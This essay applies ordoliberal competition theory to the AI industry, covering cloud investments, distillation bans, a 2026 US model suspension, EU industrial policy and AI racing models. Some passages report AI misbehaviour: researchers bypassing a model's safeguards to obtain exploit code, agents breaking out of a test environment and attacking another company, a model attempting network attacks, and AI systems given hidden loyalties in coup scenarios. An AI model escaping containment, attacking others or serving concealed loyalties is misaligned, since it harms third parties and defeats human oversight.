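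Meta's complaint about price deserves an answer, because Eucken's rule required equal prices for all customers and would not justify free access for a few. The order restores the earlier conditions, including free "service messages", which businesses use to reply to people who have written to them. If both a bakery and OpenAI can reply for free, the order only removes a surcharge on competitors. If chatbots burden the system far more than bakeries do, a charge based on the cost of that burden would be fair.

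The Commission took six months to issue the order, whereas its big antitrust decisions took three to seven years. Such orders can protect a newcomer without a permanent list of duties, but they rest on a preliminary view of the facts. If the Commission turns out to be wrong, Meta will have carried its competitors' messages for up to three years.

### Partnerships with cloud companies

The largest independent developers depend on cloud companies for money as well as chips. The amounts have grown substantially since merger authorities examined the main partnerships.

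| Partnership | Terms by early 2025 | Main findings of merger authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion invested since 2019; a share of revenue; rights to use OpenAI's technology; exclusive cloud provider until January 2025 | Britain: influence since 2019, but no later change to control. EU: no control |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion committed; Amazon as main cloud and training partner | Britain: Anthropic's British business too small for a review |
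| Google and Anthropic | About $3 billion invested; a 14 per cent stake without votes or board seats | Britain: no material influence |

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on these three partnerships, using documents the agency had compelled the companies to supply. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Some investors also gained consultation rights and confidential information about the developers' models and finances. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change clouds and could leave other developers short of chips and engineers. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

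A spending commitment lowers the net price a cloud company pays for its stake in a developer. If the company invests $4 billion and the developer has to spend $3 billion of this on cloud services that cost $2 billion to provide, the company earns back $1 billion. It therefore pays only $3 billion for a stake that would cost an investor with no cloud to sell $4 billion. This lets it outbid such investors, and a smaller cloud company without billions to invest may lose the developer's business even if it charges less.

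Merger authorities mostly let the partnerships pass because merger control concerns who controls a company. EU merger control applies only when an investor gains the possibility of decisive influence over the other firm. A chip supplier can have a great deal of influence over a developer that depends on it without meeting that test. Böhm was concerned with power in this broader sense, which German law already partly covers by including purchases that give an investor "competitively significant influence". In 2023 the Bundeskartellamt considered that Microsoft had such influence over OpenAI, but it could not review the deal because OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany at the relevant time.

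Extending the German test to the whole EU would let authorities review partnerships early, but they should not presume that partnerships harm competition. Without outside money, Anthropic might never have become a serious competitor to Google and Microsoft. It now sells its models through all three large clouds, and Microsoft agreed to invest in it in November 2025. An ordoliberal could therefore allow the investments and ban the terms that close markets, such as exclusivity or letting the investor's own model team see the developer's secrets.

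### Training on a competitor's answers

Developers can build a model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500, then spent less than $100 using them to turn a small Meta model into a passable assistant. OpenAI, Anthropic and others forbid customers to train competing models this way.

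Developers argue that the ban on distillation helps them recover what they spend on a model. Suppose a laboratory spends $4 billion on a model and earns $500 million a month above its running costs, so it needs eight months to recover the money. If distillation lets rivals match the model after four months and drive the price down to running costs, the laboratory recovers only half, and investors may not pay for the next model. A customer who dislikes the ban can buy from someone else or choose an open-weight model. On this view, the clause protects performance competition, because a copyist has not produced anything better.

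The first argument against the ban is that it rests on contract rather than property, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms give customers the rights to the answers they receive. In effect, customers may use what they have bought for anything except competing with the seller. When all the main sellers impose similar terms, customers cannot escape them by switching, and the terms begin to resemble Großmann-Doerth's self-created law. The laboratories also trained their own models on books and websites, often without asking their authors.

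Eucken thought patents gave their holders too much power, even though a patent expires after 20 years and the inventor has to publish the invention in return for protection. A contractual ban has no expiry date and doesn't require the developer to publish anything.

EU software law has a precedent that favours copyists. The British company World Programming bought licences for statistics software made by the American company SAS, studied how it behaved and wrote a program that did the same job. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a licensee may study a program in this way, and EU law voids contract terms that forbid it. But World Programming's engineers still had to write their own code, whereas a distiller can collect millions of answers automatically, which leaves the original developer less time to earn back its costs.

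The strength of the barrier depends on how well the ban works. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders, and investors have kept financing the leaders, so neither side's worst fear has come true. A reasonable ordoliberal rule would let a developer forbid bulk copying and disguised accounts, but would void the ban for each model after a fixed period, perhaps a year from its release. Officials would only have to set one period for all developers, whereas the as-if standard would require them to estimate firms' costs. Developers could weaken the rule by withdrawing a model just before its year was up, though they would lose the customers who still relied on it.

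### Abuse by a developer that earned its lead

In Böhm's image of the race, a competitor may run as fast as it can but may not trip anyone. This suggests that a developer that leads because its model is better should be allowed to charge high prices, keep its parameters secret and release a feature that makes a customer's product obsolete. It should not be allowed to demand exclusivity, or to withhold service from a customer to stop that customer from competing.

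Dependence is a better trigger for such a rule than dominance, since a software company may depend on a developer with only 25 per cent of the market. Section 20 of the German competition statute protects firms that depend on a supplier and have no sufficient and reasonable alternative, even if the supplier is not dominant. Many software companies can switch models within weeks, so the rule would bind few developers today. It would cover more of them as customers became locked in, without a new law or a list of named firms.

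In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a programming tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf could still offer other companies' models, so it was probably not dependent on Anthropic in the sense used in German competition law. If it had been, an ordoliberal court could reasonably have required several months' notice, and supply on normal terms until Windsurf was acquired.

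Price is harder to judge when a developer competes with its own customers. Suppose a laboratory sells a programming assistant for $100 a month, and the average subscriber uses computing power that costs the laboratory $60. A rival that builds its assistant on the same model pays the laboratory $300 for the same use at list price. If it matches the $100 price, the rival loses $200 on every subscriber, even if its software is better. In 2010 the Court of Justice condemned similar conduct by Deutsche Telekom, which had charged rivals more for access to its telephone lines than it charged its own retail customers.

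A simple rule would require a developer that others depend on to charge its own products the same price for access to its model as it charges outsiders. Bork would object that the developer might comply by raising its subscription price, so that subscribers would pay more to keep rivals in business. An ordoliberal accepts this risk because those rivals force the developer to keep improving its assistant. Genuine volume discounts should remain lawful, as long as outsiders can get them too.

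The hardest case is a laboratory that uses its best model only in its own products. The strict *Bronner* test still protects what a firm developed solely for its own use, so a laboratory could avoid these duties by never selling access to its strongest model. That would be worse for competition than selling access on imperfect terms. Forcing every laboratory to sell access to its best model would prevent this, but it would also remove much of the reward for building one. Eucken's principles do not settle how much of that reward a leader should keep.

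## Can a state order the AI market without steering it?

Every ordoliberal rule for chips, clouds or models depends on a state that firms cannot bend to their purposes and that does not pick favourites among them. In a 1932 essay, Eucken argued that the German state had become weaker as it grew, because each economic task it took on gave some industry or party a new reason to press for favours. Alexander Rüstow gave a speech that year, now known as "Free Economy, Strong State", in which he called for a state that stood above economic interests, and both men used "strong" to mean hard to lobby rather than large.

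### Capture

Economists say that firms have captured a regulator when it serves them instead of the public. In 1971 George Stigler of the Chicago School argued that this was the normal result of regulation, because a few firms with a lot at stake lobby harder than millions of customers who each lose a little. AI regulators are especially vulnerable to capture because they need the developers' engineers, data and computing power to test a model.

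According to CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a state can watch a few large developers more easily than many small ones, but the large ones can also capture it more easily. The paper comes from a Brussels think tank's project whose supporters include Amazon and Microsoft.

Ordoliberals reply that regulatory capture is the best argument for general rules. An official who enforces a ban on exclusive discounts has fewer favours to offer than one who grants licences, so firms gain less by befriending that official. This argument is convincing about enforcement but less so about how the rules are written. A rule that every developer must spend $50 million testing each model treats all firms alike, yet the cost per model equals 0.1 per cent of sales for a developer with $50 billion in sales and 50 per cent for one with $100 million.

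### Who chose the rules?

If an office is independent enough to resist lobbying, voters may also be unable to correct it. Werner Bonefeld, a political theorist who writes in the Marxist tradition, argues in *The Strong State and the Free Economy* (2017) that ordoliberals wanted the state to protect the market from democratic demands as well as from cartels. Thomas Biebricher argues in *The Political Theory of Neoliberalism* that if interest groups had taken over parliament, as the founders believed, it is unclear who was supposed to build the strong state, unless it was somebody outside parliament. The timing supports these critics' case, because Eucken and Rüstow were attacking a weak state in the last year of the Weimar Republic. Eucken opposed the Nazis who replaced it, but he wrote far more about what the state should do than about how citizens could control it.

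Vanberg, whose account of the Freiburg School draws on James Buchanan, answers that the rules get their legitimacy from the citizens who live under them, and that economists can only advise. Citizens have an interest in winning privileges for their own trade and also in living under rules that grant no privileges, and these interests can conflict.

Suppose a country has ten industries, and a law that keeps newcomers out of one of them earns that industry $5 billion and costs each of the others $1 billion. If all ten obtain such a law, each gains $5 billion but loses $9 billion, leaving it $4 billion worse off. Every industry will lobby for its own law, but all ten could agree to a constitution that forbids such laws.

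This answers the charge that ordoliberals want experts to rule, but it weakens their doctrine. If citizens choose the rules, they can also choose subsidies for a national AI champion, and an ordoliberal can only tell them that they are making a mistake. Another reason to settle the rules early is that people agree most easily before they know who will gain. A company that already expects to be one of three licensed developers has no reason to give up the licence.

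### When a rule becomes management

Technical markets strain the doctrine in a different way, because opening them to competition can require detailed rules about product features. The Commission had to list nine features to open the iPhone to rival watches and 11 for AI assistants on Android. A critic could fairly say that officials who decide how a phone pairs with a headset are doing a product manager's job.

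Ordoliberals can reply that a rule should state the result and leave the method to the firm, just as a ban on phosphorus lets match makers choose another chemical. But a firm that dislikes the result can comply in a way that achieves nothing, as Apple's first process for installing rival app stores suggests, and officials then often have to give more detailed instructions. Eucken would have seen this as a reason to prefer breaking up the firm, because a break-up needs little supervision afterwards.

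### Washington's voluntary framework

The United States tested the idea of a neutral state on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", and officials help to choose those partners. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

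Much of this would trouble an ordoliberal even if everyone involved behaved well. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department did this after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Three days after the order, the president told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The government was therefore in a dispute with a company whose products it was vetting and also wanted to buy.

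Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

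The concern arose from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that older and weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models Anthropic tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in the results of these tests. Even so, a general rule against this capability would also have covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, which both stayed on sale.

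The government also had a serious case. By Anthropic's account, the underlying model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Three days after its release, nobody knew whether one gap in the safeguards meant there were others. A mistaken suspension leaves customers without the model for a few weeks, while a successful attack on a bank or power grid could do far more harm. That is a good reason to let the government suspend models quickly, but not to let it do so without a published test.

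On 26 June officials allowed Mythos back for a group of more than 100 American companies and agencies. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. Working closely with the government, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Officials did not design the filter, but they influenced how a commercial product treats ordinary requests, which is the sort of management the critics of detailed rules have in mind.

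On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) relays a CNBC report that officials had begun to choose which companies got early access, which developers used to decide themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

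### Licensing in practice?

Adam Conner argues that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system for AI. He uses the term in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, and sets out the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. He argues that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a developer that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will treat the next request as an instruction. He warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested, and nobody outside would know.

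That is a warning about what could happen, not evidence that it has, and Conner accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. Still, his main point is hard to rebut. For the purposes of competition, a firm needs a licence if it cannot safely sell without an official's agreement. On that definition, the evidence of June and July supports him for the leading American laboratories, but not for everyone. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that cheaper open models would fall outside the review.

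The administration finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. The administration briefed a select group of technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source firms, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. More than two dozen organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, argued in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that a framework known only to the largest firms could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those firms' models.

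Anthropic's account supports part of this worry. The company worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the approach in the order. After the controls ended, it promised the government early access to its models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing. It is also drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, though it has invited other developers to join. Yet the company did not control the officials who shut down its best product, and it has called for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. The exemption for open models would also be odd if the large laboratories had written the framework for their own benefit.

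The relationship between Anthropic and the government is better described as mutual dependence. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a government able to turn off the company's models at will. The government wanted the models. Eucken had warned that a state that encourages private power comes to depend on it. Here the two sides agreed on terms that no outsider could read.

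The democratic critics and the ordoliberals ought to agree about what went wrong. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and review by judges. Eucken could have agreed with most of this. He would have opposed Conner's further suggestion that Congress might override individual decisions, for the same reason he wanted ministers kept out of the monopoly office's work.

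### Europe's money and its sovereignty

European officials have steered the market more openly, mostly with money. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for four "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In April the Commission raised the number to as many as five. By June investors had sent in 76 expressions of interest, so officials will have to choose among them. At $30,000 a chip, five sites would need about $15 billion of chips. If the operators buy from Nvidia, most of that money will go to the industry's dominant firm, although the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent.

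Defenders of the plan see the sites as infrastructure, like ports or railways, that European start-ups could use when American cloud companies have no spare chips. That is a fair reason to want more data centres in Europe, but not to have officials choose five of them. A government that kept to ordering policy could speed up building permits and grid connections for anyone who wants to build a data centre.

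Sovereignty has also entered competition cases. When the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated as gatekeepers, it linked fair cloud markets to Europe's "strategic autonomy". One of the two commissioners quoted in the announcement, Henna Virkkunen, has "Tech Sovereignty" in her title. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers* (2026) treats the move as part of the sovereignty agenda and notes that it risks angering Washington. A lawful and useful rule does not become process policy just because an official likes a side effect. The test is whether the Commission would treat an equally large French or German cloud company the same way, which nobody can observe until one exists.

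### Sorting the measures

Eucken's distinction applies clearly to some of these measures. The table also includes two American deals from August 2025, in which the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China.

| Measure | Ordering or process policy? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Government stake in Intel | Process | Supports one named firm |
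| Share of Nvidia's and AMD's China revenue | Process | The state profits from sales it controls |
| EU gigafactories | Process | Officials choose sites and investors |
| Official choice of "trusted partners" | Process | Decides who gets a product first |
| Secret threshold for covered models | Unclear | Applies to all developers, but they cannot read it |
| Suspension of Fable and Mythos | Unclear | A safety measure without a general standard |
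| Limits on exporting advanced chips | Unclear | General rules, but they divide up customers by country |
| DMA duties for cloud providers | Mostly ordering | General criteria, applied to two firms |
| A law allowing suspensions, with a published test and appeal | Ordering | Binds every developer equally |

The suspension is the most instructive of the unclear cases. An order to a single firm can be ordering policy rather than process policy if it applies a general rule. A food inspector who closes one restaurant, for example, applies a hygiene rule that every other restaurant can read and has to follow. If Congress had passed a law against selling models that give attackers a certain level of help, the same suspension would have been ordering policy. It looked like steering because there was no such rule. The same action against a firm can therefore fall into either category, depending on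 whether it applies a general rule.

Chip export limits are harder to classify, because publishing them does not settle whether they order the market or steer it. They apply to every American chip designer and serve security, which ordoliberals accept as a task of the state. But they also decide which countries can build large AI systems, and so redirect trade on a larger scale than Eucken's currency officials ever did. Once the US government takes a share of the revenue, it also has a financial reason to allow sales, much like the finance minister Eucken imagined running a state electricity monopoly.

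### One order, several states

Eucken and Böhm wrote for a country whose government had authority over the firms that mattered. No government has authority over all the firms that matter in AI, because the leading developers are American, the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese, and TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

The June 2026 suspension also cut off customers in Europe and Asia, who had no vote in the matter and no court to appeal to. Yet it was too narrow, because one of the models that matched Fable on the Amazon report was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Washington had no comparable way to withdraw it. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

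Chips are such a chokepoint. American export rules apply to TSMC's factories because the factories use American technology, and since 2020 the United States has used those rules to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. The country with the most power over Taiwanese chip production uses that power for reasons that have little to do with competition.

The EU relies on the size of its market. It can tell Google how to treat rival assistants on phones sold in Europe because Google wants to keep selling there. This works for rules of conduct, which a firm can follow in one region. It works badly for break-ups, which Eucken preferred, because a company can't be broken up in only one region. Even the milder remedies cause diplomatic conflict. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology in September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation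 in response.

Some governments also block foreign models. Avenir Suisse criticises South Korea and Italy for temporarily blocking DeepSeek, arguing that the Chinese model was bringing competition to their markets. Both countries cited privacy, and an ordoliberal could accept a privacy rule that applied just as strictly to American chatbots.

Governments have tried to agree on competition rules before. The Havana Charter of 1948, meant to set up an international trade organisation, had a chapter on cartels, but the United States never ratified it. Members of the World Trade Organization dropped competition policy from their negotiations in 2004. The Treaty of Rome succeeded because six neighbours accepted a common court. For AI, CERRE recommends a looser partnership between the EU and "middle powers" such as Britain, Canada and Japan, with moderate state control and more dispersed private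 power. Such a group could offer developers a large market under one set of rules. It would still depend on American and Taiwanese firms for chips, and might have to choose between enforcing its rules and securing that supply.

### Constant rules for a changing technology

Eucken wanted economic policy to stay constant so that firms could plan. In AI, politics has disrupted the rules at least as much as technology has. President Biden signed an order on AI safety in October 2023, President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and a new review with a different purpose began in June 2026. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. A developer starting a two-year data-centre project therefore cannot know which law will apply when the centre opens.

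Technological change does make detailed rules outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Few models had exceeded that threshold when lawmakers chose it, but by mid-2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30. The fixed threshold is easy to apply and leaves no room for favours, but within two years it covered a different kind of firm than lawmakers had in mind.

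General standards last longer than specific ones. The EU's ban on abuse of dominance has kept its wording since 1957 and has covered vitamins, tyres and app stores. But firms learn what the ban means only from cases. The big technology cases took between nine and 17 years, while an AI model may be obsolete within a year.

Lianos's *Synthetic futures and competition law* offers a way to act sooner. It distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they know what might happen but not how likely it is, and ignorance, where they know neither. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suits only risk. For the other two, Lianos recommends precaution, meaning that authorities act on credible signs of serious harm, rely on simple presumptions, and adjust their remedies as they learn. Acting before power forms is close to Eucken's own advice, but step-by-step adjustment conflicts with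 constancy, and judging which signs of harm are credible leaves officials a lot of discretion. Precaution is easiest to defend where waiting could do permanent damage. Authorities can lift a suspension after three weeks, but nobody can recall published weights, and undoing a merger is slow and costly.

An ordoliberal could keep the standard and the procedure constant and change only the thresholds. Parliament would legislate the duty and the right of appeal, and an independent office would revise the thresholds in public once a year, for models released after each revision. The AI Act already lets the Commission amend its threshold, though without a fixed schedule, and the Commission is not the independent office Eucken wanted.

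Some standards adjust without officials rewriting them. The scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting scores a failed safeguard partly by how far the failure takes an attacker beyond widely available tools. If open-weight models trail the leaders by four months, a new hacking ability counts as exceptional for only about four months. The weakness is that the least careful developer sets the level for everyone, because once one company publishes a dangerous model, the same rule lets all the others sell a similar one.

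## Does spreading frontier AI across more firms make it less safe?

Ordoliberals usually welcome a new AI developer because it gives customers another firm to turn to. People who put safety first may regret it, because the new firm could release a dangerous model and adds to the pressure on other developers to move fast. They disagree sharply about some remedies for concentration but hardly at all about others.

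### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the concern that AI developers will neglect safety to finish ahead of their rivals. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

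Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. A team with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so cutting its own safety adds little to the risk of disaster.

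Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 5 | Their own capability | 3% | 1.3% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how strong they are, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. More teams generally mean more risk, except in the bottom row. There, skill matters much more than risk-taking, so only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

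In this model, most of the risk comes from the first few rivals. In the no-knowledge case, with e and μ both 1, the risk is zero for a single team, 50 per cent for two, 75 for four and 80 for five. The frontier already has about four closed developers, so on this model a fifth would add much less risk than the second did. The model is therefore a stronger argument for having only one developer, or one rule that binds them all, than against adding another competitor.

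*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. The risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories and 81 per cent with four or five. With three laboratories, a common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a forecasting group. If Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common limit still lowers the risk to about 4 per cent, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

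An ordoliberal could also draw a reply from Gan's model, in which laboratories race mainly because the first to arrive is likely to win a large commercial prize. If a head start counts half as much towards winning, the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent, and a smaller prize has a similar effect. Gan notes that a head start counts for less when customers can switch to a later model. Rules that stop a leader from locking in its customers could therefore slow the race, even though their purpose is to strengthen competition.

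Competition can also directly reward firms for investing in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on a shared AI model invest more in safety when they compete on safety than when they coordinate to maximise joint profit. But competition also cuts the profits that pay for the investment. The argument is most convincing where customers bear the harm and can tell which product is safer. A hospital may pay more for software that makes fewer dosing errors, but few customers will pay more for a chatbot because it refuses to help someone else build a weapon.

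Companies' behaviour partly fits the racing models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4. Insiders attributed this to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI said automated tests had sped up the work. That may explain some of the change but hardly all of it, since testers also complained of too few resources.

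Safety commitments have become more conditional too. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any change and to keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that this promise was part of the company's first safety policy. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone.

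Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now promises a delay when the company has a clear lead or when all its serious competitors have strong safeguards. It adds that Anthropic might also pause in other cases. Anthropic thus comes close to admitting that its rivals' conduct affects how careful it can be. A laboratory that is far ahead has time for safety, which is an argument for letting leaders keep their lead.

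Competing firms can still show restraint. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. But within weeks it was releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind in a laboratory game led human players to develop AI less safely. If companies behave the same way, the main worry is firms that are losing ground, and a market with more firms has more of them.

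### Misuse and open weights

A developer of a dangerous model has to keep criminals from misusing it and thieves from copying it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone. If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. Developers read the same research and watch each other, so their mistakes will tend to coincide and the true increase is probably smaller. But if a developer publishes the weights, its mistake alone is enough to make the model available to anyone.

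Moonshot's Kimi models show how hard it is to publish weights safely. In July 2026, the British and American government testing institutes examined Kimi K3 before the company released its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. When told to break into a simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The simulated network had no defenders, so this result applies to small, badly protected companies rather than banks.

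For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data but kept general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports results from the company's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, K3.1 Pro solved 81 per cent, and a version trained with the material left in solved 90.5 per cent. The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement, and the rest remained in the model Moonshot was preparing to publish. It probably achieved so little because the ability to find and repair faults in code includes much of what an attacker needs.

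Moonshot could answer that it kept to its aim, because DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test and the best closed models are stronger still. Like the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting, this aim lets developers justify each new release by pointing to earlier ones.

Moonshot's other defence is that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years. This is a benefit, particularly for small organisations that would never get onto an official list of trusted partners. But an attacker needs only one flaw that a defender forgot to fix. If open-weight models trail closed models in computer security by six or seven months, companies with access to the closed models have that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a similar tool.

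Proliferation thus depends more on whether anybody publishes weights than on how many firms there are. Ten closed developers could each withdraw a model or block a customer, but Moonshot, which publishes its weights, can do neither for a copy that someone else runs. The number of firms still matters, because a challenger with few customers has more to gain from giving its model away than a leader does. Closed developers also have to prevent theft. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible", and a small laboratory is likely to be less secure than a large one.

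### Inspecting a few firms or many

Fewer firms are easier to inspect. Suppose a thorough examination of one model takes 20 specialists three months, or five person-years. Three developers that each release two models a year would need 30 specialists, and ten developers would need 100, and the laboratories pay such people very high salaries. Distance also makes inspection harder. The two institutes ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. Eucken's view supports the safety camp here, since he thought a state that had failed to supervise hundreds of cartels could supervise a few unavoidable monopolies.

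But inspectors learn a lot by comparing several firms. Researchers at Amazon found the gap in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, and a comparison with other companies' models showed that the gap was less unusual than officials had feared. An inspector with only one firm to examine would have had to rely on that firm's account of what was normal.

Models of AI races reach different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, both race. When it is high, both hold back once they are tied at the limit of what is safe. At intermediate risk, either outcome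 is possible. Hidden progress is harmful in this model because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic, since developers release models every few months and respond to each other constantly. Their result supports requiring firms to disclose the capabilities of models they use only internally.

### What concentration puts at risk

A market with one careful developer would avoid the race, but everyone would depend on the same model, so one flaw could harm all its users at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from a single security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. When the US government had Fable switched off in June 2026, customers could still turn to OpenAI or Google.

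A firm that many others depend on is also hard to punish. In 2013 US Attorney General Eric Holder told the Senate that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, because criminal charges might hurt the whole economy. A safety regulator would face the same difficulty if hospitals, ministries and the army relied on the model it wanted to suspend. The developer would know that the regulator did not dare to suspend it.

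The gravest danger is that a few people could use AI to take political power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone trying to do this has always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. Once AI can do their work, a small group may no longer need them. Leaders could fill institutions with AI systems that obey only them. Someone at a developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that governments later buy. Or a few people could keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons.

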